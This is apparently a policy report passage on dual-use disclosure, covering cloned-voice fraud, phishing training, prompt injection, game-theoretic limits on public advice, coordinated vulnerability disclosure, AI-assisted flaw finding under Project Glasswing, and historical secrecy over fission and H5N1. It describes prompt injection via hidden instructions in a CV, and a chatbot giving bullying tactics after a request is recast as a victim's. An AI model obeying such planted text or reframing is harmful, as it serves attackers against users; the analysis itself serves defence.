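The factors can differ widely between cases. In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds that a doctored picture can take over a phone through its photo app, and the maker has a fix ready. In a real case from 2019, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded a British energy company to transfer $243,000.

| Factor | Photo-app bug | Cloned voice |
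|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Quite likely, since many people hunt for such bugs | Few would have at first; now almost anyone can buy voice cloning |
| Can attackers apply it? | Only skilled ones, until someone publishes a working program | Yes, with a cloning service and a short recording |
| Can defenders apply it? | Yes, the maker can | Yes, if they change how they check who is calling |
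| Who will work on a solution? | One company that is clearly responsible | Many organisations, none of them responsible for the whole problem |
| Does a solution exist? | Yes, a complete one | Partly |
| How does it spread? | By automatic update | One firm or household at a time |

People can't protect themselves from cloned voices just by listening harder. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a large experiment in which listeners spotted 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In another study, people asked whether a voice was AI-generated were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested scam calls, and its 22 participants did worse than chance. Those who had been taught about phishing got an average of 9.6 out of 16 clips wrong. The study is too small to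 show that such teaching does harm, but it gives no sign that the teaching helps.

The evidence is much better on training people to resist phishing emails, which also exploit misplaced trust. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. Employees who clicked on a link in a simulated phishing email saw a training page or, in the control group, an error message. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

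*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more encouraging. It reports that susceptibility to phishing fell 52% over six to eight months of continuous training. But the lowest rate came in August, when many employees were on holiday, and the study did not fully rule out other explanations. Ho and colleagues also found that some lures fooled 1–2% of people and others more than 30%, so a falling rate can mean that the emails got easier to spot. The trial by Ho and colleagues is better evidence because it compared trained and untrained employees.

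Changing procedure would probably do more than training. An accountant who always rings the chief executive back on a known number doesn't have to judge the voice. A large employer can impose this rule on all its staff, so it can spread faster than Shevlane and Dafoe's argument suggests. But the rule slows every honest request, and nobody can impose it on a grandmother whose grandson seems to be calling from a police station.

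The balance also depends on when people learn something. Releasing an easy voice-cloning tool before criminals had one would have helped them a great deal and defenders rather little. Now that criminals have the tool, warning the public should reduce harm even if few people act on the warning.

### What has happened since the warning

AI systems have since turned out to have a technical flaw of the kind Shevlane and Dafoe worried about. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as text in a CV telling the system to approve the application. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands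 and data separate, but a language model doesn't distinguish between them because it only predicts what text comes next, so he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". But the company trained an AI attacker to find new injections, retrained its browser agent to resist them, and gave the new version to every user. So a flaw with no complete fix can still have a partial one that reaches users quickly, at least when one company runs the system. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it gives no figure for how much the risk fell.

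The history of SQL injection also makes software look like a weaker model for other fields, because it shows that a complete fix doesn't guarantee fast protection. People first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after many websites had left the fix unused for years. It became rare only after a decade of data leaks.

AI also lacks some of the institutions that help make it safe to disclose software flaws. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an exercise in which members of the public reported flaws in language models. It notes that such reports inform users but can also guide bad actors before anyone has fixed the flaw. It also notes that AI has no established culture of flaw reporting like the one for software vulnerabilities.

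Who gains more depends partly on how much effort defenders put into finding solutions. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 1.24 about attacks for every one about defences. The ratio averaged 2.15 in a further set of surveys. Zhang suggests that attacks are easier to publish because an attack has to work only once, whereas reviewers expect a defence to withstand everything.

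That is weak evidence that defenders are falling behind, because companies often keep their defences secret and one good defence can stop many attacks. The count also depends on who is considered the attacker. Zhang classes tools that help people evade facial recognition as attacks, though their users may see them as protection.

More defensive work would not necessarily favour defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI tools for finding software flaws may also help attackers, and that how to steer the balance towards safety remains an open question. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts the value of asking which side is ahead overall, and asks instead how AI will shift the balance. This approach suits Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, which works best for comparing specific ways of releasing a specific finding.

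### An adviser who cannot tell who is asking

Advice given to one person at a time can have the same effect as publication if the adviser doesn't know who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues, whose games were described in an earlier section, give an everyday example. They told the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, but it refused. They then said that they suspected a coworker of planning this against them and asked what strategies to expect. It gave them a list, which a bully could also get by pretending to be the target.

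*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker and someone investigating an attack can submit the same malicious code. A filter that examines only the code can't distinguish between them. Asking people about their intentions doesn't solve this, because attackers can lie.

Mattsson and colleagues ask whether a sufficiently clever adviser could find advice that helps only defenders. Their Theorem 2 says that, in a large class of games, three things can't all be true:

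- The advice always enables the defender to find her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't find his.
- Both of them receive the same advice.

A small example shows why. A guard can watch only one of a warehouse's two doors at a time. A burglar takes goods worth 3 if he tries the front door unwatched, goods worth 1 if he tries the back door unwatched, and nothing if he tries a watched door. The guard does best to watch the front at random three quarters of the time, because the burglar then averages 3/4 at either door. From this the burglar can work out his own best strategy. Both doors are worth trying, so he only needs to find q, the fraction of the time he should try the front. He should choose q so that he averages the same whichever door the guard watches. He averages 1 − q when the guard watches the front and 3q when the guard watches the back, so 1 − q = 3q,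 and q is a quarter.

With only two doors, either side could have solved this without help, but the slow part with thousands of options is finding out which ones are worth using. An attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can see which options she should use, and he can test each of his own against it to find which do best. He then only has to solve a set of simultaneous equations, which is much easier.

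The same conclusion holds in Proposition 4, which uses a game where the secret is easier to see. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two sites, and an attacker sends a force with half their combined strength to one of them. The stronger side wins. The defender wins ties at the right-hand site, and chance decides ties at the left-hand site. An even split is possible with guards of strength 3, 5 and 8, but not with 3, 5 and 10. With hundreds of guards, it can be extremely hard to find out whether an even split exists. The defender's best plan uses an even split if there is one, so an attacker who sees the plan learns whether one exists. If it does, he should attack the left-hand site two thirds of the time instead of half.

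### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers zero-sum games that the two sides play only once, except those with certain unusual ties. The attacker must be able to solve the equations and be at least as good at calculating as the defender. Nothing may distinguish the two recipients, so the information can't be in a code that only the defender can read. The result matters only if the attacker couldn't have found his best strategy unaided, which depends on a conjecture in computer science that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

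Any two of the three conditions can hold together under that conjecture. An adviser who says nothing never helps the attacker, and one who can speak privately to the defender can help her fully without helping the attacker.

The theorem is about what each side can work out, and it doesn't show that public advice does more harm than good. Suppose the guard always watches the front door and the burglar knows it, so he takes 1 from the back every time. If an adviser then publicly explains the best strategy and the guard follows it, the burglar averages only 3/4. He is worse off even though he has learned as much as the guard.

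The games also assume that both sides can carry out any strategy they find. Real attackers may know what to do but lack the materials, as most would-be bomb-makers do. In that case, public advice favours the defender more than the theorem suggests. The assumption is more realistic when the attacker needs only a computer.

### When the adviser knows a fact that neither side knows

So far the adviser has been better at calculating than the two sides. Mattsson and colleagues also study an adviser who instead has more information. In Proposition 5, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the attacker and defender each choose one to search. If only one chooses correctly, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

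Without advice, the defender averages 1/2. If the adviser tells only her where the treasure is, she always goes to the right place. Half the time the attacker goes there too and she gets 1/2, and the other half she gets 1, so she averages 3/4. If the adviser tells them both, they both go to the treasure and she gets 1/2, the same as her average without advice.

Proposition 6 shows that public advice can sometimes do as well as private advice. There are four equally likely states, and in each of them only one side's choice affects the result. In states A and B, the defender gets 1 if she makes the right choice, whatever the attacker does, and her right choice differs between the two states. In C and D, the attacker can hold her to 0 if he makes the right choice, whatever she does, and his right choice also differs between the two states.

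| State | Whose choice matters | Her payoff if the adviser reveals every state | Her payoff if the adviser reveals only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hers | 1 | 1 |
| B | Hers | 1 | 1 |
| C | His | 0 | 1/2 |
| D | His | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The adviser gives the same message in states C and D, so the attacker knows the state is one of the two but has to guess which. The defender loses nothing, because she couldn't act on a more precise message. Her average of 3/4 is as much as she would get if the adviser told her everything in private.

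This is the two-way claim in its simplest form, since the adviser publishes what only the defender can act on and withholds what only the attacker can act on. Few real findings are useful to only one side. Mattsson and colleagues also note that finding the best selective disclosure can be computationally very hard, even in a restricted class of security games.

### Three ways around the trade-off

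An adviser can try to tell defenders from attackers. Mattsson and colleagues suggest screening users in advance, or asking follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than a bully. But an attacker can invent answers, or behave well until the advice is worth having. How well screening works depends on how much the adviser can check and how hard it is to pose as a defender.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes checking credentials instead of relying on what users say. Someone asking an AI model which features of a virus's surface are recognised by antibodies might have to show a biosafety certificate. If the model would otherwise have refused, this gives honest users a way to get an answer. Requiring credentials for questions the model already answers for anyone is a greater burden, but Wybitul estimates that even a rule covering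 every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Access controls would not fully solve the dilemma, though, because they tie people's names to their questions and could exclude researchers in countries without the right certificates. A certificate is also evidence of training rather than good intentions, and trained people may get the most from a dangerous answer.

Another approach is to choose what to include. When Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude for an answer that would help only a sincere victim, it said that it couldn't guarantee one, then suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager, which is of little use to a bully. But a victim who doesn't know what tactics to look out for gets less from this advice than from the full list. In the games covered by Theorem 2, this kind of selection always leaves the defender worse off, because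 her best strategy is itself what helps the attacker. The adviser can withhold something without hurting her only when some facts are useful to just one side, as in Proposition 6.

The remaining option is to give less helpful advice, such as an approximate answer. Developers have commercial reasons not to do this, since honest users want the best answer and may go elsewhere for it. Giving less helpful advice makes most sense when attackers need more precision than defenders. For example, a householder can decide to replace a faulty lock without knowing how the fault works, but a burglar has to know how to exploit it.

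## Does giving software defenders a head start protect everyone else?

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program first reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that makes the program. The finder gives the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before publishing the details. The vendor hears first because it is usually the only party that can fix the program for everyone who uses it.

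### Why finders set deadlines

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in a long-running dispute over whether to publish software flaws. People who favour secrecy point out that publishing a flaw helps attackers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites evidence that attacks using a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. People who favour publication reply that a vendor has little reason to fix a secret flaw quickly, since its customers can't see the problem and will bear most of the losses.

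Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled this dispute in 2008. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle's Gambit* that a coordinator in the model decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release a fix. The best policy is a deadline long enough for the vendor to write the fix but short enough to make it act.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, attackers who have found a flaw by themselves cause losses of 4 a week until the vendor releases a fix. If the flaw becomes public before then, losses rise to 36 a week. The vendor bears a quarter of all losses because some customers leave. A faster fix costs more to write, at 900/t for one that takes t weeks. The vendor chooses the release date that minimizes its own total cost.

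| When the finder publishes | Fix ready | Cost of the fix | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Week 30 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| After 15 weeks | Week 15 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| After 5 weeks | Week 10 | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| At once | Week 10 | 90 | 360 | 450 |

Without a deadline, the vendor takes 30 weeks to fix the flaw because it ignores three quarters of the harm. Publishing the flaw immediately brings the fix forward to week 10, but attackers do far more damage in the meantime. A five-week deadline is too short, because the vendor would rather miss it than rush that much. With a 15-week deadline, the vendor releases the fix on the last day, so the finder never has to publish an unfixed flaw.

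The vendor already had the means, skill and authority to fix the flaw, and the deadline gives it a motive. Like the threats Schelling studied, the deadline works only if the vendor believes the finder will enforce it. Vendors do seem to work to deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, allows them 120 days. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on software flaws, found that the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, although vendors' fixed release dates could produce a similar pattern.

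### Is it worth looking for flaws at all?

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked whether finding flaws does any good. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, summarises two of Rescorla's reasons for doubt. If a program has many flaws, removing one hardly changes how many are left. And if someone else would have found the flaw anyway, finding it first achieves less than it appears to.

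Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker needs one to break in. If defenders fix 30, the attacker can still look for the other 970, and publishing the 30 exposes every user who is slow to update. If the program had started with only 40 flaws, fixing 30 would leave the attacker 10.

The value of disclosing a flaw also depends on how likely attackers are to find it themselves. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, many disclosures would tell attackers about flaws they might never have found. But if attackers are about to find a flaw, fixing it first is well worth the exposure.

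AI seems to be making rediscovery more common. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public fix, so even a hint can be an attention hazard. Maintainers of the Linux operating system now ask people to treat any flaw they find with an AI model as already public.

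These cases weaken the argument that attackers would probably never have found the flaw, but they don't show that flaws are scarce. In software whose age Lbath and colleagues could establish, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in mid-to-late 2026 as in 2025, with no sign of the supply running out. Rescorla's first doubt is therefore still partly justified, though defenders can search much faster than they could in 2004.

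### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders early access to a tool for finding software flaws, rather than early notice of a particular flaw. The tool, a model called Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws with little human help, and had completed the simulated network attack described in an earlier section. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, to defend their own software and open-source software, whose code is public. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

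Project Glasswing is an example of defenders-first access, which gives vetted defenders a dangerous capability or finding before others get it. Mosk used the launch to measure the effects in a working paper covering about 177,000 publicly recorded flaws from January 2024 to October 2026. The paper compares the launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from access throughout. The main comparison covers the six months before the launch and the six months after. If the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the difference in growth measures the effect of access.

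Before the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed an average of about 29 flaws each per month. Afterwards, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The firms didn't become slower at fixing flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to them. When Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect, which suggests the firms' disclosures had not already been rising faster than those of the Chinese firms.

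Anthropic didn't choose the firms at random, and their disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms outside China. That comparison ends in May, before Anthropic widened access, so it misses the months when the increase was largest. Some of the 26 may also have already had access, because Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 other organisations at launch without naming them. The comparison with Chinese firms, which produced the 120% figure, is also flawed because those firms are mostly much smaller and work under different disclosure rules. Access probably increased disclosures, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

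Other counts also show a sharp rise in disclosures. According to Lbath and colleagues, public records of new flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record. Neither count isolates the effect of Glasswing, because people were using other AI tools too.

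### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

Disclosing more flaws gives attackers more to exploit, so the effect on attacks matters more than the number of flaws found. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Mosk estimates that access reduced this share by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. He calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", because only 13 firms had access.

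The fall in the share doesn't mean that attacks fell. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' new flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. That was about 1.7% of the total when the firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month. If disclosures double and attackers still exploit 6.5 a month, the share falls to about 0.9%.

But the steady number is also good news, because the extra disclosures did not lead to the matching rise in attacks that supporters of secrecy might have feared. The model seems mostly to have found flaws that attackers weren't using. Some of those fixes may still prevent attacks, because before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already prepared most of the exploits they used in its first six months. The figures are also consistent with a moderate rise or fall in attacks, but not with a doubling.

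Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in the speed of attacks either. For flaws known to have been exploited within 90 days of publication, the US government took a median of two to five days to list them as exploited in each year from 2022 to 2026. Attackers may not yet be using the new models much, or official records may not capture that use.

### Fixes that nobody has installed

Mosk's data don't show whether users installed the fixes, and evidence from organisations that run software is much less encouraging. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches looked at flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, as listed in a US government catalogue. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, about 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to finish a fix rose from 32 days to 43. Sistany adds that the share left untouched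 rose from 12% to 16%.

The organisations seem to have been working at least as hard as before. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of fixes. Sistany reports from Qualys's figures that the workload from these flaws grew by 78%, while the median time to fix a flaw, among those that were fixed, stayed at nine days. Organisations fixed those flaws about as quickly as before, but they fixed a smaller share of the total. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes Verizon as explaining that there are often too many flaws and "not enough time for patching all of them".

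These results don't contradict Mosk's, because vendors write fixes but operators (the hospitals, banks and other organisations that run the software) install them. A vendor can release twice as many fixes as before, just as quickly, while its customers install a smaller share of them. Verizon's figures are for 2025, before Glasswing, so they can't show whether the extra fixes overloaded operators, but they do show that many were already falling behind.

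Under the formula from the previous section, the effect of publication depends heavily on how many targets install the fix. If a perfect fix reaches 90% of targets, publication reduces harm unless attacks rise at least tenfold, but if it reaches only 26%, a rise of about 35% is enough to cancel the benefit. The 26% from Verizon's report is only a stand-in for the share of targets fixed, because an organisation that had updated nine of its ten computers would not count as having fully fixed a flaw.

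### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on the systems that need it. A published fix can reveal where the flaw was, so defenders who haven't updated are exposed to anyone who has studied the fix. Lbath and colleagues report that AI models have turned fixes into working attacks within hours in demonstrations.

Part of the gap can occur before users have anything to install. Open-source projects often add a fix to their public code before they release the next version. Anthropic examined a set of fixes for the Firefox browser and found a median of 19 days between the fix becoming public and its release. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since started releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of roughly monthly.

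How soon a fix protects everyone else depends partly on how updates reach users. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's automatic update service takes seven days to get a fix to 90% of the Windows devices enrolled in it. Without such a service, a fix for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to research cited by Lbath and colleagues. In another study, half of the vulnerable computers had the fix within 27 days when updates installed silently, compared with 41 days when people had to install them.

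Automatic updates help because they remove a decision that busy people tend to put off. They are less suitable for hospital scanners and factory controllers. Someone may have to test these devices with each new version before relying on them, and giving the vendor a head start doesn't speed up that testing.

### Flaws that vendors know about and haven't fixed

Vendors have their own backlogs. Anthropic says that within a month of the launch its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them not yet disclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. He found that vendors fixed flaws as quickly as before, but this covers only flaws they had fixed and disclosed, so it is weak evidence about the ones still waiting.

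Finding flaws in other people's software can create an even larger backlog. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that report flaws to outside maintainers. Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the reports that researchers had selected carefully, but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. The method of reporting may not explain the whole difference, because the programmes differed in other ways and some reports had been sent only recently. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs have forced some programmes that pay for flaw reports to close.

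Sistany argues that software makers now need to measure what they do with the flaws they find. He proposes that each vendor report its coverage before every release:

coverage = flaws fixed / flaws identified

He calls the flaws left unfixed the "residue", and warns that it contains a disproportionate share of those built deeply into a product's design, because vendors tend to fix the easiest ones first. These deep flaws may also be the most useful to attackers, though he admits that some valuable flaws are easy to fix. The list of unfixed flaws is also a hazard, because an attacker who steals it gets confirmed weaknesses sorted by severity without having to search the code.

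A vendor that finds a flaw in its own software also escapes the pressure that Arora, Telang and Xu described, because nobody outside the company knows about the flaw or can threaten to publish it. If a tool lets vendors find far more flaws themselves, more of their findings will come without a deadline. The main pressure left is the fear that an outsider will find the same flaw.

European law doesn't yet fill this gap. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required vendors to send an early warning within 24 hours, and a fuller notice within 72, when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their products. Sistany points out that knowing about an unexploited flaw doesn't trigger this duty. The Act's requirements for handling and fixing flaws begin only in December 2027. A vendor might fix flaws early to avoid having to send a warning, but Sistany replies that this only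 changes the order in which its engineers fix flaws and doesn't increase the number they can fix.

If vendors had to report every flaw they know about, a vendor could avoid the duty by not looking for flaws. A US directive issued in June 2026 avoids this problem for federal agencies. For the most dangerous flaws, it can set a three-day deadline that starts as soon as an agency's own records show the flaw on one of its systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had already required agencies to feed those records to a central dashboard, so it can see if an agency stops looking. No authority has a comparable view of what vendors know.

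### How long should the head start last?

Landolt and colleagues built a model to study when an AI developer should release a system that helps both attackers and defenders. The developer can release it to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers get it. A defender has to find each flaw, write, test and release a fix, and wait for users to install it. An attacker has to either find the flaw and work out how to use it, or learn from the published fix.

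Each step has a weekly chance of success, κ, that depends on the AI system, so it takes 1/κ weeks on average. The times below are the totals across all steps for one flaw, based on Landolt and colleagues' estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview. They leave out what attackers learn from fixes.

| Who has which model | Attacker ready | Fix released |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the older model | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
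| Both have the newer model | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has the newer model | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the newer model speeds up the fix by three weeks but speeds up the attacker even more, so the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to about three weeks. If only the defender has the newer model, the fix comes out a week and a half before the attacker is ready. Users still have to install the fix, and Landolt and colleagues assume that full coverage takes nine weeks regardless of which model each side has.

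In the main case, with two software flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing the model to everyone at once. With one flaw, the best head start was 12 weeks. Under varied estimates of the models' abilities, giving defenders the model first was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

The argument for some head start is stronger than the argument for 168 days. Landolt and colleagues asked a language model to play five security experts and estimate from test results how fast the models work, instead of measuring it directly. They also had to choose a figure for what delay costs the developer, and a higher cost shortens the best head start.

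A developer can't guarantee how long a head start will last. Lbath and colleagues describe GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that came out about four months after Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview. In a test by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Other estimates put open-weight models four to eight months behind in security work. If attackers can get a similar model after four months, keeping Mythos Preview from them for longer will help defenders little.

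Even so, four months can be enough to do a lot of good. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used early access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. A few large vendors write software that billions of people use, and each fix can protect every customer who installs it. Giving these vendors the model first therefore protects many people who never get access to it. For example, a Chinese hospital running Windows can install Microsoft's fixes even though no Chinese firm could join Glasswing.

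### Who gets left out

Firms without access may also get some of the benefit, because outside researchers change where they look. Vendors often pay these researchers to report flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 of them, none of whom had access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws as before in the code of other firms outside China, and also more in Chinese firms' code, though few researchers worked on the latter.

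The numbers behind those percentages are small. For researchers who had mainly studied Glasswing firms' code, the drop there was about one flaw every two years, and the rise elsewhere was about one every three. Some of the drop may have begun before the launch. Other outsiders also joined in, so total outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled. The researchers who moved can't have made up for much of what the excluded firms missed.

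Makers of Chinese and Russian products, such as Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky, could not get the model at any stage. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control imposed by a private company. Anthropic has a reason to be cautious, because a firm that governments can compel to share its tools may end up helping attackers as well as defending. But people in many countries use these firms' products, and most of them have no say in who gets the model.

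Their exposure can also harm other people. Mosk notes that attackers take over Chinese-made routers and cameras and use them in large networks of infected devices. If Glasswing firms become harder to attack, attackers may turn to products like these, much as car thieves in Mexico turned to cars without trackers. Mosk's study would be slow to detect such a shift. For the Chinese products in his data that attackers eventually exploited, the first evidence of exploitation appeared a median of 175 days after publication, while for the Glasswing firms it usually appeared the same day.

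Excluded firms may eventually get a comparable open-weight model, but attackers can download it on the same day. In the table above, these firms move from the first row to the second, where the attacker's lead is longer, without getting the head start in the third. To avoid that, a developer would have to extend its early access to them, or one in their own country would have to offer its own. Where neither is possible, a Glasswing firm that finds a flaw in open-source code can still help by getting it fixed before such a model arrives, since excluded firms use that code too.

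## How have scientists limited who learns of dangerous findings?

A programmer who finds a software flaw can report it privately to the vendor, who can usually fix it. In early 1939, physicists who thought that uranium might be used to make a bomb had nobody comparable to tell. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and this chain reaction could release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

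### The fission papers

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs Szilard's scheme from letters and interviews. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. In the meantime, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

Leading British physicists agreed to the pact to withhold results, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. As far as the team knew, only two refugees were behind the pact, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. They needed published results to win funding for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected copies of unpublished papers circulating in four countries to reach Germany anyway. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases, which convinced many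 physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Only a government could do much with that result, and several acted on it. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research.

Secrecy was more successful in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded others to do the same. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged without government involvement for American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates.

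Weart thinks one of the withheld results might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, might be used in a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret, but agreed when a senior colleague asked him to. In January 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the absorption and got a figure that was too high. Germany gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of.

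More recent research suggests that publishing Fermi's figure would have made little difference. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, show that Bothe's graphite, the purest Germany made in quantity, contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any the Americans considered. Another German physicist found the boron within months. The army acknowledged it in a February 1942 review but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany no longer had American petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite, and its steel industry needed all the coke it could get. The Americans found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and had the authority to take over a manufacturer's production. In 1939, Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German programme, had also predicted the same figure as Fermi's.

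Park and colleagues deal only with graphite, but Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper explaining how a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that might itself be split. Weart thinks the paper could have given Germany an essential clue. But in June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process without recognizing its significance, and in July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had much the same idea as Turner. Secrecy may have denied Germany some help, but there is no good evidence that it prevented a German bomb.

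### Bird flu and the plan to redact

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

An attacker would have needed training in virology and a well-equipped laboratory to use the methods. Few people had both, though far more than could have built an atomic bomb in 1939. Among defenders, laboratories that monitor bird flu could check new samples for the same mutations, and vaccine researchers could prepare for a virus that had them.

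In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended removing key details from both papers. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board feared bioterrorism and an accidental release. The board also thought publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accident more likely, according to a Nature News report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ, 2012). National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that only selected scientists would have received the full details under the plan.

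Nobody had a system for choosing who should receive the withheld details of the H5N1 bird flu experiments. Laboratories in countries such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam had an especially strong claim to them, because most human cases had occurred there. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, vet their staff and stop the staff from passing the details on. In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization, made up mainly of flu researchers, concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly and supported full publication.

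The NSABB reviewed revised versions of the papers in March and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka credits the reversal partly to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. His team had explained that a key protein in the circulating viruses needed very few mutations for the viruses to spread between ferrets. That finding is worth sharing with the people who monitor the virus, but it would also encourage anyone who wanted to make those changes deliberately.

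The US government accepted the board's advice in April, as Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*, and both papers were published by the end of June. Laboratories that track H5N1 have since looked for mutations of this kind. No one is known to have misused the papers, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because attempts would be rare and perhaps hard to detect.

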